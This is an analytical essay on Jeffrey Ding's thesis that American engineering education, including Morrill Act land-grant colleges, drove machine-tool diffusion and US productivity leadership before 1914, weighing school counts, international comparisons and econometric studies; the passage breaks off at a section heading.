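# American Engineering Education and Land-Grant Colleges in Jeffrey Ding's Account of Technology Diffusion

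## What does Jeffrey Ding claim about engineering education and American economic power?

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how science and technology affect relations between countries. He received his doctorate from the University of Oxford in 2021, and Princeton University Press published his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in 2024. In both his thesis and the book, he asks how technological revolutions change the ranking of great powers, including why countries that produce major inventions sometimes fall behind others.

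Ding takes his American case from the Second Industrial Revolution, which he dates from 1870 to 1914. During this period, the United States overtook Britain in productivity. Ding's explanation begins with machine tools, which are powered machines, such as lathes and milling machines, that cut metal or wood into parts. American firms used them more widely across industry than British or German firms did. He argues that they could do so because the country had built up a large supply of competent mechanical engineers. Some came from land-grant colleges, which drew money from the federal land that the Morrill Act of 1862 gave to the states. Others came from technical institutes, and engineering societies helped spread good practice.

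### The theory and its rival

Ding argues against the theory that a country becomes the strongest economy by dominating a leading sector, meaning a new, fast-growing industry, early on. In a podcast interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he gave British cotton textiles and German chemicals as examples of leading sectors. According to the theory, the country that makes the breakthrough earns monopoly profits, which support the rest of its economy until foreigners catch up. A review published by the IMF (2024) credits historians such as Paul Kennedy, who wrote *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, with popularizing this view.

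Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies instead of leading sectors. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses across most of the economy and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. Ding emphasizes the diffusion of such a technology, or its spread into regular use across firms and industries, rather than its invention. He therefore looks at all the potential users of electricity, whereas a leading-sector theorist looks at the companies that make electrical equipment.

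The two accounts part ways on four points.

| | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Early, while the new industry is growing fastest | Decades later, after many industries have adapted to the technology |
| What gives a country its edge | Inventing first and keeping the profits | Adopting more widely than its rivals |
| How many industries grow more productive | A few new ones | Many, old and new |
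| Which institutions help | Research laboratories and advanced scientific education | Schools and societies that widen the pool of ordinary engineers |

If the hard part is getting thousands of ordinary firms to use a technology properly, a country needs someone competent in each of them. Having outstanding scientists and keeping their knowledge from leaking abroad matter more if the hard part is invention. Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the education, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of people able to apply a general-purpose technology and that standardize good practice. In the abstract of his 2024 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, Ding stresses "education systems and technical associations that broaden the base of engineering skills."

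A wide base and a brilliant top are different things, and a country can have one without the other. Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, his Oxford thesis, makes the point with an earlier case. France had the elite École Polytechnique, but through the mid-1830s only a third of its graduates went into the private sector. England had two universities until 1826, and British school attendance was low for an industrial leader. Britain also had, by the middle of the century, 1,020 associations for spreading technical knowledge, with about 200,000 members. Britain led in mechanization all the same. (Ding notes that some historians think better of France's middle-level technical schools.)

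### How machine tools made identical parts

At the start of the nineteenth century, almost all American manufacturing took place in small workshops. *Mechanization Takes Command* (Atack, Margo and Rhode 2019) describes a proprietor, perhaps with one assistant, making goods entirely by hand with simple tools. A craftsman who built a gun or a clock this way filed each part until it fitted the parts next to it, so it fitted only that gun or clock.

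A lathe spins a workpiece against a cutting tool to make round parts such as screws, pins and shafts. On an ordinary lathe, the machinist has to stop and reset the tool for each new kind of cut. A turret lathe carries several tools on a revolving block, so the machinist can set them all once and then swing each into place in turn, for hundreds of parts in a row. In a milling machine, the cutter spins while a table feeds the workpiece past it. This makes flat faces, slots and, with a shaped cutter, curved profiles. Ding dates the turret lathe to 1845 and the universal milling machine, an especially versatile type, to 1861.

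With both machines, accuracy depends on the set-up rather than the worker's hand. Once a skilled machinist has fixed the tools and stops, the thousandth part gets the same cuts as the first, in the same order and to the same depth, apart from the effects of wear. If the parts are uniform enough, any one of them fits any copy of the product. This is called interchangeable manufacture, or the American system. Ding concedes that perfect interchangeability was not feasible in the middle of the century and that some industries may still not have achieved it by 1914, but his argument requires only enough uniformity for mass production.

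The methods moved from one trade to the next. *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson 2010) traces this through Brown and Sharpe, a Rhode Island company that had a contract to make sewing machines. During the Civil War, Frederick Howe, who ran an armory making Springfield rifles, asked the firm to build turret lathes. Joseph Brown improved the design, and the company both sold the lathes and used them to make its sewing machines. Howe also noticed that workers were still making twist drills by hand, so Brown developed the universal milling machine. In the mid-1870s, the head of the sewing machine department persuaded Brown that a machine for grinding straight and tapered work would sell widely, and Brown invented one.

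In 1867 Brown and Sharpe sold its universal milling machine to 31 other machine tool makers and to 27 other companies, whose products ranged from ammunition to jewelry. Its shipments of machine tools grew from 54 a year in the 1860s to 904 a year in the 1890s. Workers also spread the firm's methods. Thomson identified 106 prominent Brown and Sharpe workers and found that almost 70 percent of them moved on to other firms, including three who went to Cadillac.

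Sewing machines, bicycles and cars all need many small, accurate metal parts. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, on whom Ding relies heavily, saw the machine tool industry as a shared pool of know-how, because its engineers could solve a problem for one customer and reuse the solution for the next. By Rosenberg's account, makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars adopted improved metal-cutting techniques one after another between 1880 and 1910. Even famous manufacturers were slow to change, with Singer not fully adopting the American system until the 1870s and the McCormick reaper company not until the early 1880s. The delay fits Ding's argument because it means the benefits of inventions from the 1840s and 1860s came in the decades when the United States was overtaking Britain.

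### The evidence for machine tools before 1914

American labor productivity rose from about 90 percent of the British level around 1870 to 118 percent around 1910. Germany rose from 60 percent to 76 percent over the same years and never caught up. On another standard measure, total factor productivity, which compares output with capital and labor together, the United States was still at a little over 90 percent of the British level in 1909–11 but was ahead by 1919–20. Ding argues that estimates of capital for the period are too uncertain to rely on heavily. That is fair, but the United States may have overtaken Britain on this measure only after 1914.

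Ding reports the spread of machine tools through the number of their potential users, which rose from 95,000 workers in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910. The figure comes from another of Thomson's papers and counts people who might have used a machine tool, not machines in use. The number of machinists, a narrower count, grew by a similar proportion, from 33,700 to 479,000 in census figures that Thomson compiled.

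Because growth at home does not establish a lead over other countries, Ding compares machine intensity, measured as horsepower per hour worked. In 1907 the American figure was more than twice the British one, and more than twice the German figure for 1909. This is probably the best single number in his favor, but it is a proxy, since horsepower driving a rolling mill or a loom counts just as much as horsepower driving a lathe. Direct counts of machine tools per employee start only in 1930. By then Germany trailed the United States by just 10 percent overall, though by far more in some tools for mass production, including 80 percent for broaching machines, which cut a shaped hole or slot in a single pass.

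British engineers toured American factories in the 1850s, and one of them, the famous toolmaker Joseph Whitworth, reported how eagerly Americans "call in the aid of machinery in almost every department of industry." The visitors did not think the American machines were better. British machine tools were often better made, and Ding holds that they stayed so throughout the Second Industrial Revolution, although one of his sources for this is a report from 1855. German builders also did finer work in some fields. This supports Ding's argument, because if the Americans had owned the best machines, a leading-sector theorist could have attributed their rise to superior invention. Ding told The Wire China, a news magazine, that the United States of the time was "very far from the scientific research frontier."

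Ding also cites evidence that growth was broad. From 1899 to 1941, 33 of 38 American sectors averaged at least 1 percent annual growth in total factor productivity. But most of those years fall after 1914, a period in which he credits electricity with much of the growth. His figures for 1899 to 1909 are more relevant, and they show that nearly 60 percent of a sample of 80 manufacturing industries averaged gains of one to three percent in output per labor-hour. A group of "great inventions" that roughly matches the supposed leading sectors accounted for only 29 percent of total factor productivity growth.

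Growth was broad, which is a problem for the leading-sector account, but it is harder to say whether machine tools made it broad. Construction and retailing each contributed more to productivity growth in the first two decades of the century than the leading sectors did, and neither had an obvious use for machine tools such as turret lathes. Ding acknowledges that the industries using these machines were a minority of manufacturing, which produced less than a quarter of national income. But he points out that better metalworking also benefited railroads, as well as farms, through the mechanical reaper.

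### Why not electricity or chemicals?

Ding accepts electricity as a general-purpose technology but objects that it arrived too late. Early factories ran every machine from one steam engine or water wheel, through belts and overhead shafts. When owners first bought an electric motor, they mostly put it where the steam engine had been and kept the belts, so all the shafts still turned even when few machines were in use. The large savings came when each machine got its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. That did not become the usual system until after the First World War.

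Most of electricity's effect on American economic growth came after the First World War. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and 55 percent in 1919. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to growth in output per person between 1899 and 1929, and 0.98 points a year between 1919 and 1929. Some of the effect must have come before the war, since electric motors already supplied a quarter of factory horsepower in 1909.

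The chemical industry is easier to dismiss as a source of American economic power. American chemical output in 1905 was worth $92.1 million, against about $330 million for tobacco, and in 1914 the country had seven dye makers. Germany was the leading chemical power and accounted for more than 85 percent of the world's dyestuffs in 1913, but it failed to overtake Britain in overall productivity. Chemical methods spread to other industries, such as glass and oil refining, largely after MIT engineers began in the 1920s to break every process down into a few common operations.

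Cars also came late. The country had 8,000 of them in 1900, and Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913. Steel is harder for Ding to dismiss, because its timing fits and American output went from a fifth of Britain's in 1871 to 4.6 times Britain's in 1912. Ding answers that no one country monopolized the key inventions and that British mills specialized in more expensive, higher-quality steel and continued to export more of it. One of his export comparisons dates from 1922, well after the period, though trade data for 1899 and 1913 point the same way. These arguments don't rule out a large domestic benefit from cheap steel. Some of that benefit could fit Ding's own account, because better steel made better cutting tools.

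### The causal chain

Ding argues that colleges and engineering societies produced more mechanical engineers, which led to wider use of machine tools. In his account, this wider use raised productivity, which made the United States the leading economy.

The final step, from productivity to economic leadership, holds almost by definition because Ding measures leadership mainly by productivity. The step before it, from machine tools to productivity, has the right timing and a plausible mechanism, but the evidence is correlational. Ding notes that general economic conditions or many unconnected improvements could also produce growth across many industries.

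Horsepower and productivity figures cannot be used to test the two earlier steps, from schools to engineers and from engineers to machine tools. Those steps require evidence about who trained the engineers and who brought the machines into the factories. The men who left Brown and Sharpe took with them methods they had learned on the job, so the machine shop trained people too.

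## How did American colleges come to train mechanical engineers, and how much was due to the Morrill Act?

Until about 1870, Americans learned mechanical engineering on the job, at firms such as Brown and Sharpe. College courses in the subject multiplied over the next forty years, while the United States was overtaking Britain. Ding links the growth in courses to the Morrill Act. But private donors paid for some of the best early schools, and the plans for one of the most famous, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predated the law.

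### How the Morrill Act worked

Justin Morrill, a congressman from Vermont, got a first version of his bill through Congress in 1859, but President James Buchanan vetoed it. Abraham Lincoln signed the second version in 1862. It gave each state 30,000 acres of federal land for each of its senators and representatives. New York, with 33, got 990,000 acres, and Rhode Island, with four, got 120,000. States with enough federal land inside their borders chose their acres there. The others received certificates, called scrip, which they had to sell to buyers who could then claim land in the West.

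The federal government had taken much of this land from Native nations, often for little or no payment. In *Land-Grab Universities* (2020), the historian Robert Lee and the journalist Tristan Ahtone traced almost 11 million acres of it to nearly 250 tribes, bands and communities.

Each state had to invest the proceeds as a permanent endowment and spend the income on at least one college. The college's main purpose was to teach agriculture and the mechanic arts, which then meant engineering and other practical subjects concerned with machines and manufacture. It could also teach classics and other sciences, and it had to teach military tactics. States could not spend the endowment on buildings, so legislatures, towns or donors had to pay for them.

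The grants were worth very different amounts. Many states sold their scrip at the same time, which pushed the price far below the $1.25 an acre the government normally charged for land. Rhode Island's share brought Brown University only $50,000. Ezra Cornell, who had made a fortune in the telegraph business, bought much of New York's scrip, used it to claim pine forest in Wisconsin and waited for prices to rise. The new university named after him eventually made about $5 million.

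Historians disagree about who wanted these colleges. Mann's *A Study of Engineering Education* (1918), a report for the national engineering societies, described an enormous number of petitions to state legislatures for scientific training. In 1852 the Illinois Industrial League, whose petitioners called themselves members of the "industrial classes", told the state legislature that Illinois lost a third to a half of its products every year because workers were ignorant of science. Jonathan Turner, one of the movement's leaders, complained that the old colleges produced "laborious thinkers" when industry needed "thinking laborers."

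Nathan Sorber's *Land-Grant Colleges and Popular Revolt* (2018) argues that the colleges had less democratic origins in the Northeast, where the founders were mainly scientists, politicians and well-off reformers who wanted to modernize the economy. In Sorber's account, ordinary farmers turned against the results, and members of the Grange, a farmers' organization, objected that the colleges did little for farming families. In the 1890s, under public pressure, Connecticut took its land-grant money away from Yale's Sheffield Scientific School, one of the country's oldest engineering schools, and gave it to an agricultural college at Storrs. Rhode Island took its money away from Brown. Illinois may have differed from Connecticut, but Sorber's evidence makes it hard to treat the Act as a plan for industry that the public had asked for.

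### From the machine shop to the college course

A shop apprentice usually began with chores and filing metal at a bench. He moved on to lathes and other machines, and if he was promising or knew the owner's family, he might get a place in the drawing office, where he learned to design. Mann found it difficult to name a single builder of locomotives, steam engines, machine tools or farm machinery between 1820 and 1870 who had any special schooling for the work. Schools did train civil engineers, who design canals, bridges and railroads. The Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, had taught them since 1829, and the military academy at West Point trained others.

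Monte Calvert, in *The Mechanical Engineer in America* (1967), called the older route shop culture and the newer one school culture. The owners and managers of established machine shops, especially in the East, led shop culture. They thought an engineer had to know what work cost and how to manage men, and doubted a professor could teach either. The college men wanted more mathematics and science, and hoped a degree would give engineers the standing of doctors and lawyers. Calvert treats this as a long conflict in which the shops kept much of their influence until late in the nineteenth century. The early colleges therefore had to persuade employers that their graduates could do the work.

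The Worcester County Free Institute of Industrial Science in Massachusetts, which opened in 1868, tried to do this by running a machine shop. It was not a land-grant college; local manufacturers and other donors paid for it. Students worked beside paid mechanics and made goods that the shop sold, so their work had to meet customers' standards. They also took classes in mathematics, science and drawing. The Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, also not a land-grant college, opened in 1871 with money from a family of engineers and emphasized laboratory work more. Robert Thurston, its professor of mechanical engineering, set up a laboratory where students tested engines, lubricants and the strength of metals.

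In 1885 Thurston moved to Cornell, a land-grant college. Its Sibley College of mechanical engineering grew from 63 students in the mid-1880s to more than 600 in 1901. These figures come from *La educacion de los injenieros en Estados Unidos, Alemania y Suiza* (1903), the Spanish translation of a lecture that Dalby, a London professor, gave to British mechanical engineers.

Cornell students learned to make wooden patterns and the molds for metal castings, forge metal, turn it on lathes and fit parts together. Each student spent 900 hours in the shop over four years, and three hours of shopwork counted as one hour of class. Everyone took the same course for the first three years, with calculus, mechanics, steam machinery and electrical machinery alongside the shopwork. In the fourth year, a student could specialize in steam engines, shipbuilding, railroads or electrical engineering.

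MIT introduced metalwork more gradually. In their second year, students did carpentry, wood turning and patternmaking, with the option of foundry work. In the third year they did forging and filing and began work in the engineering laboratory. The fourth year included machine tools and industrial management. Dalby estimated that shopwork took up 14 percent of MIT's course and 30 percent of Cornell's, each about 3,000 hours long. The polytechnics in Berlin and Zurich taught no shopwork, though Berlin required some of its students to spend a year in a workshop first.

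Dalby reported that American graduates easily found places in large factories, where employers paid them a living wage from the start and did not charge the fee that an apprentice's family might have to pay. Many British engineers admired the American shops but thought a future manager should learn in a real factory, where he would get to know the workers and their opinions. American shop owners had similar doubts. A student with 900 hours of practice had spent about as long at the tools as an apprentice did in four months, so he still had a lot to learn when hired.

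Cornell was also much richer than most land-grant colleges. *Technical Education In America Part 3*, a magazine article of the period, describes two shops at the State College of Maine, where students did forge and vise work on the "Russian system." Under this method, which began at a technical school in Moscow, students worked through graded exercises with each tool instead of making things to sell. The college aimed to give students enough general knowledge to take up any trade later, rather than to teach them a whole trade. As late as 1899, Iowa State College complained that its civil, mechanical, electrical and mining engineering departments were all short of room, with civil engineering housed under the roof of an old building.

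### Engineering societies and two kinds of standardization

Ding includes engineering societies in his account, along with colleges and institutes, because schools could not reach people who were already working. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, founded in 1824, held lectures and published a journal for mechanics and manufacturers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, founded in 1880, gave members a place to present papers on problems from their work. Thurston was its first president, so college men had influence from the beginning, although shop owners were powerful in its early years. Ding also mentions the American branch of an association for testing materials, set up in 1898, and the National Machine Tool Builders' Association of 1902, but both came too late to explain much of America's rise before 1900.

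The societies' clearest contribution was to standardize parts. A factory with good machine tools could make bolts and nuts that fit one another, but not necessarily those of other factories. A railroad repairing an engine far from where it was built needed every supplier to use the same screw thread. As Ding points out, a single firm had little reason to pay for a change that mostly benefited others, so an association was useful.

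In 1864 William Sellers, a Philadelphia machine tool maker and president of the Franklin Institute, proposed a standard screw thread. Britain already had one, proposed by Joseph Whitworth in 1841, but its rounded edges were hard to cut accurately. Sellers made them flat so that an ordinary machinist could cut the thread with ordinary tools. The institute recommended the design, the US Navy adopted it in 1868, and the railroads' car builders followed in the early 1870s. By 1900 it was the usual American thread for larger bolts. Small screws for instruments and light machinery still varied, and the mechanical engineers' society didn't set a standard for them until 1907.

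This is a good example of what Ding has in mind, because the design suited workers of average skill. It is weaker as evidence of an American advantage over Britain, which had a widely used thread more than twenty years earlier. Ding compares American standards with those in Germany, where he finds that machine makers began a national effort only after the First World War had started. He does not measure how many American firms had adopted common parts by 1900.

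Colleges had made less progress in standardizing what engineers learned. By 1900, most engineering courses lasted four years, with mathematics, physics, chemistry and mechanics in the first two and applications in the last two. Colleges were largely free to vary the details, and Cornell's students spent twice as much time in the shop as MIT's. One speaker, whose paper is in the *Proceedings of the International Congress of Education of the World's Columbian Exposition* of 1893, urged colleges to teach the same fundamental subjects thoroughly in every branch of engineering. A national society for engineering teachers grew out of that congress. Chemical engineers were accrediting courses in their field by 1925, but no outside body accredited courses across the branches of engineering until the 1930s.

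By 1918 the trend was partly toward specialization. Mann counted 15 specialized courses at MIT, up from six when it opened, and other colleges offered subjects as narrow as cement and automobile engineering. Reformers wanted to restore a common core. In 1900, an employer could probably assume that any mechanical engineering graduate knew some calculus and could read a drawing, but not that he had much experience with a milling machine.

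### Did engineering schools grow from six to 126?

Ding writes in his thesis that the number of engineering schools, "stimulated by the passage of the Morrill Act," grew from six in 1862 to 126 in 1917, citing the historian David Noble's *America by Design* (1977). The 1917 figure matches the count in Mann's study and almost certainly comes from it. Mann's series starts with four schools in 1860: Rensselaer, scientific schools at Harvard and Yale, and a course at the University of Michigan. The National Academies' *Evolution of American Engineering*, like Ding, starts from six in 1862. The difference between four and six hardly affects the argument.

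More importantly, only 46 of Mann's 126 schools were land-grant colleges. Another 44 were professional schools in other universities, 20 belonged to ordinary colleges and 16 were independent. The Act may have encouraged some of these too. Mann thought so, writing that legislatures that had ignored petitions for years suddenly accepted the federal grants, and that established colleges then "caught the spirit" and added engineering departments. But manufacturers were also paying for schools such as Worcester without federal help, and the total doesn't show how many of the other 80 would have opened without the Act.

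Mann's count also rises oddly fast, from 17 schools in 1870 to 41 in 1871 and 70 in 1872. The country is unlikely to have opened 53 working engineering schools in two years, and some of the increase probably reflects better reporting or new departments that existed mostly on paper. The number of graduates rose much more slowly at first.

| Decade | Engineering graduates | Graduates per million people at the end of the decade |
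|---|---|---|
| 1871–1880 | 2,259 | 4 |
| 1881–1890 | 3,837 | 10 |
| 1891–1900 | 10,430 | 17 |
| 1901–1910 | 21,000 | 36 |

The number of schools rose fivefold in the 1870s, while graduates per million people rose from three to four. In *Misconceptions about the Early Land-Grant Colleges* (1981), Eldon Johnson warned historians not to picture these colleges as the large state universities of the twentieth century, and described them as short of students and money. Many students left before finishing, and Mann found that at some schools in the 1870s only one freshman in ten completed the course. Dropouts may have taken useful skills into machine shops, so the figures for graduates somewhat understate the colleges' contribution.

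Growth became rapid in the 1890s. A second Morrill Act, passed in 1890, gave each state a yearly federal payment for its land-grant colleges, starting at $15,000 and rising to $25,000. This was steadier than the income from badly sold scrip. But electrical engineering was also attracting students, and colleges outside the land-grant system were growing too, so the second Act doesn't account for all of the growth either.

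The starting figure of six may also understate how many colleges taught engineering before the Morrill Act. In *The Education of Engineers in America before the Morrill Act of 1862*, Terry Reynolds (1992) documents engineering teaching at dozens of colleges before the Civil War, including Virginia, Alabama, Brown and Indiana, and challenges the older view that colleges of the period were hostile to practical subjects. Some offered a full engineering course, while others taught engineering or surveying as part of a general degree. Reynolds suggests that some engineers whom historians have called self-taught may have been introduced to the subject at college.

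If those colleges count, the growth after 1862 is much smaller. A fair comparison would also use a looser definition for 1917 and include the 43 other degree-giving institutions that Mann found paid some attention to engineering, for a total of 169. Compared with about 40 before the war, that is roughly a fourfold increase, rather than the 21-fold increase that Ding's figures imply. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the size of the increase depends heavily on what counts as an engineering school.

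Most of the earlier teaching, however, was in civil engineering. The course announcements that Reynolds cites are nearly all for civil engineers, which makes sense for a country that was building canals and railroads. One exception was the Polytechnic College of Pennsylvania, which opened in Philadelphia in 1853 and also taught mechanical engineering. Mann says that the first schools offered only civil engineering, and MIT's mechanical engineering course dates from 1865. Reynolds's work therefore undermines the count of schools, but it weakens Ding's point about mechanical engineers much less, because very few colleges had trained them before the Act.

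### Were 88 percent of mechanical engineering students at land-grant colleges?

In his later work, Ding also says that 88 percent of American mechanical engineering students in 1900 were at land-grant colleges. If so, these colleges mattered far more to machine building than their share of schools suggests. They plausibly had a majority, since by 1880 they already had more than twice as many students, in all subjects, as the schools of science without land-grant money. Demand for engineering was also strong. Reynolds quotes a speaker in 1908 who said that students at nearly every land-grant college had wanted the mechanic arts much more than agriculture.

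Dalby took national figures for 1901–02 from the US Commissioner of Education. They show 4,459 students of mechanical engineering, 3,140 of civil engineering, 2,555 of electrical engineering and 2,852 of agriculture. They do not separate land-grant colleges from the rest, so they cannot confirm or refute the 88 percent figure. But if 88 percent of these mechanical engineering students were at land-grant colleges, only about 535 would be left for Stevens, Worcester, Michigan and every other college outside the system. That seems low, though the count for 1900 may have used different categories.

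The figure also depends on which schools count as land-grant colleges. Cornell and MIT both do, though most people would not think of them that way, since they were private universities in the Northeast with large gifts behind them. Dalby gives 129 mechanical engineering students at MIT in 1901, excluding first-year students, who had not yet chosen a course. Together with the 661 at Cornell's Sibley College, they made up about 18 percent of the national total. Sibley's number includes some students who went on to specialize in electrical engineering, so the two schools' share of mechanical engineering students was perhaps closer to a sixth.

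The Act also mattered more to Cornell than to MIT. Cornell could hardly have grown as it did without Ezra Cornell's dealings in New York's land scrip. William Barton Rogers, MIT's first president, had drawn up a plan for a polytechnic school in Boston in 1846, and Massachusetts chartered MIT in 1861, the year before the Act. Land-grant money helped MIT through its early years, but Boston would probably have had an engineering school without it.

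Ding gives the Act much more prominence in his 2024 article than in his thesis. The thesis account of American engineering education mentions it in only one sentence, about the number of schools, after a list that includes the Franklin Institute, Worcester, technical high schools and the University of Cincinnati's cooperative course, in which students alternated between the classroom and local factories. A couple of pages earlier, Ding writes that the spread of machine tools was "not dependent on scientific knowledge, university training, or industrial R&D laboratories." He then says that American engineers benefited from training at universities and technical institutes. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he means that the training helped but was not essential.

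The version in the thesis is easier to defend because many institutions trained mechanics and engineers, and most of those Ding lists in it did not need federal land. To argue that the Act played a leading role, he would have to show that land-grant colleges trained many engineers whom the shops and private institutes would not have trained otherwise.

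## Did college-trained engineers make machine tools spread faster in the United States?

Even if the land-grant colleges trained engineers whom nobody else would have trained, Ding has to show that those engineers brought machine tools into more factories. He relies mainly on comparisons between countries. Britain had about 2,600 students in full-time higher technical education in 1901, while 4,459 Americans were studying mechanical engineering alone at about the same time.

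### How far behind was Britain?

The United Kingdom had about 41.5 million people and the United States about 76 million, so the totals exaggerate the gap. Per million people, the figures are:

- Britain: 2,600 ÷ 41.5 = 63 students in all technical subjects
- United States: 4,459 ÷ 76 = 59 students in mechanical engineering

Relative to its population, America had almost as many students in mechanical engineering alone as Britain had in all technical subjects, so it must have had more engineering students overall. Adding Dalby's figures for civil and electrical engineering brings the American total to 10,154, or 134 per million people, about twice the British rate. But the comparison can't show how many more mechanical engineers America was training, because the British figure doesn't separate them from other technical students.

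In his thesis, Ding also cites the historian Michael Sanderson, who estimated that by 1906 the United States had 14,130 engineering students, about ten times as many as Britain and about five times as many per person. This estimate is better evidence for Ding because it compares engineers with engineers. But it still leaves out most of the people Britain trained, since British mechanical engineers typically learned through apprenticeships and were proud of it. A fair test would count competent mechanical engineers in both countries, however they had learned the work.

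### Why didn't Germany's engineers give it the lead?

Germany is a harder case for Ding because it had plenty of engineers. In *Engineering Growth*, Valencia Caicedo and Maloney (2020) estimate that the United States had 84 engineers with degrees per 100,000 male workers around 1900, and that the northern states had 160. They use figures of 250 for Germany, from the economic historian Göran Ahlström, and 200 for France. The American number is rough because records of graduates were incomplete and the two economists assumed that half the engineers in the census had degrees. Even if all of them had degrees, the United States would still have trailed Germany.

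Ding answers that German engineering education was too theoretical. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal*, he adds that it matters how well engineers are connected to one another and to people in other fields, and again mentions Germany's slow standardization.

Independent evidence supports the view that German training was theoretical. Dalby found no shopwork in the Berlin course, and Germans themselves complained about the problem. Kees Gispen's history of the German engineering profession, *New Profession, Old Order* (1989), describes professors who wanted more theory, partly to raise engineers' social standing, and manufacturers who wanted practical schools below college level. Prussia expanded those schools in the 1890s, so Germany also had more practical engineers whom a comparison of colleges misses.

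Ding doesn't test whether theoretical training slowed the spread of machine tools. He could check, for example, whether German firms that hired from the practical schools bought more milling machines than firms that hired from the polytechnics. Without such a test, his explanation is too flexible, because he can credit the engineers when a country with many of them does well and blame their type of training when it does badly.

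There may also be less to explain than Ding assumes. In *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (1998), the economic historian Stephen Broadberry compared the three countries sector by sector. German manufacturing was roughly as productive as British manufacturing before 1914. Germany's overall productivity was lower largely because so many Germans still worked on farms, where productivity was poor, and better mechanical engineers would not have done much to change that.

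### The machines came before most of the graduates

Rosenberg wrote that by 1880 the spread of machine tools through American industry had begun to reach "torrential proportions." Yet Mann counted only 2,259 engineering graduates in the 1870s, many of them civil engineers, so the colleges can't have done much to start that spread.

Broadberry's figures add to the timing problem in Ding's account. American manufacturing workers already produced about twice as much as British ones around 1870, and the ratio was similar just before the First World War. The United States overtook Britain overall mainly because people left farming and services became more productive. If these figures are right, machine tools may help explain why American factories were ahead, but college-trained engineers can't explain how the factories got ahead. The engineers could still have helped them keep their lead while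 British industry was also improving.

The number of graduates is also small beside the number of workers. There were almost 1.5 million potential users of machine tools in 1910, or 336 for each of Ding's 4,459 students. Those students are only a few years' intake, so counting everyone who had graduated is fairer. Mann's totals for 1871 to 1910 add up to about 37,500 engineers in all branches. Even if all of them were still working and had gone into machine-using industries, there would have been one engineer for every 40 users.

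Ding can reply that the ratio doesn't need to be high. One engineer can design a fixture, a device that holds each part in the same position for cutting, and hundreds of machinists can then use copies of it. Engineers also adapted the tools they used. Ding cites Thomson's study of lathe patents from 1816 to 1929, in which machinists and engineers were the two largest groups of inventors. The share of these patents that were useful across many industries rose from a third before 1866 to 60 percent in the early twentieth century.

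But the patents don't show that college made the difference. Around 1900, for example, Frederick Taylor and Maunsel White developed high-speed steel, which stays hard when red-hot and so let lathes cut much faster. Taylor had a degree from the Stevens Institute, but he had served an apprenticeship first and studied for the degree while working at a steel company.

Graduates probably mattered more after 1890, when there were enough of them to staff the drawing offices of large firms. They are therefore more likely to have helped machine tools spread into bicycle and car manufacturing than into gun and sewing machine manufacturing, which adopted the tools earlier.

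### What statistical studies have found

Comparing three countries can't separate the effect of engineers from the effects of everything else that differed between them. Economists have tried to isolate it better by comparing American counties and states.

In *Engineering Growth* (2022), the published version of the engineering study, Maloney and Valencia Caicedo test whether counties with more engineers in 1880 are richer today. Engineers may have moved to places that were going to prosper anyway, so the two economists use an instrument, meaning something that changes the number of engineers but has no other effect on income. Their instrument is distance to the nearest land-grant college. They use this distance and other local conditions to predict how many engineers each county had, then check whether counties with higher predicted numbers are richer.

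In the published version of Maloney and Valencia Caicedo's paper, differences in the density of engineers in 1880 account for county incomes that are about 10 percent higher today. Their 2017 draft put the effect at 16 percent. The 2020 working paper defines the difference as one standard deviation, roughly a typical gap between a county and the average.

The method works only if the colleges affected income solely through engineers. Valencia Caicedo and Maloney offer some good evidence for this. Distance to a college didn't predict the number of lawyers or doctors in 1880, and college locations were unrelated to manufacturing in 1850 and 1860. But land-grant colleges also did agricultural research, which raised nearby farm productivity for a time, and they brought other educated people to a county.

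The 1880 census also let people describe themselves as engineers. Colleges had produced very few engineering graduates by then, so they seem unlikely to have trained enough people to change the number of engineers in counties across the country. Distance to a college may partly reflect other characteristics of those counties.

The study's evidence on technology is indirect. States with more engineers in 1900 adopted hybrid corn and tractors earlier, and more of their homes had computers in 1993. Counties with more engineers in 1880 had more horsepower per factory in 1930. This last measure is closest to Ding's subject, but much of that horsepower came from electric motors, and 1930 is well after his period. A more useful finding is that engineers in 1880 did not predict a county's manufacturing output in 1860 but increasingly predicted it from 1880 to 1920. Ding would expect this pattern,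 although it doesn't show which machines the factories used.

Ehrlich, Cook and Yin (2018), in *What Accounts for the US Ascendancy to Economic Superpower*, study the Morrill Acts directly, using a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much American growth changed after 1862 and subtract the change in Britain over the same years. The result is the effect of the Act if growth would otherwise have changed similarly in both countries. They estimate that the Act raised growth in American income per person by 0.98 percentage points a year over thirty years and added 0.64 college students for every 100 people aged 18 to 24.

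The growth estimate is too large to be believable. Compounded over thirty years, it would make Americans about a third richer, and Mann counted only about 6,100 engineering graduates between 1871 and 1890. The colleges taught other subjects too, but they were small. (The paper also reports 0.68 extra universities per thousand Americans, which would mean more than 50,000 of them by 1900. Presumably this should be per million.)

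The more likely explanation is that the estimated effect of the Act includes the effects of other changes. Congress passed the Homestead Act and the Pacific Railway Act in the same year, and the country was fighting a civil war. Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat the analysis across states, leaving out states affected by the other two laws. States still grew faster after founding a land-grant college. But states that were well organized and expected to grow may have founded their colleges sooner.

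The economist Michael Andrews found a better comparison for some colleges. States often considered several counties before choosing a site, and he compared the winner with those that narrowly missed. The losing counties had also seemed suitable, so they should resemble the winner more than an average county does. Andrews used the comparison to study local invention and farming. When Valencia Caicedo and Maloney limited their own analysis to the counties on his list, having more engineers still predicted higher income, though the sample was much smaller.

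These studies make it more plausible that engineers helped local economies and that land-grant colleges had some effect on growth, but none of them measures the adoption of machine tools. Testing Ding's claim would require records of which firms bought lathes and milling machines, such as Brown and Sharpe's sales books, matched with information on how those firms' engineers had trained.

### Other reasons American firms used more machines

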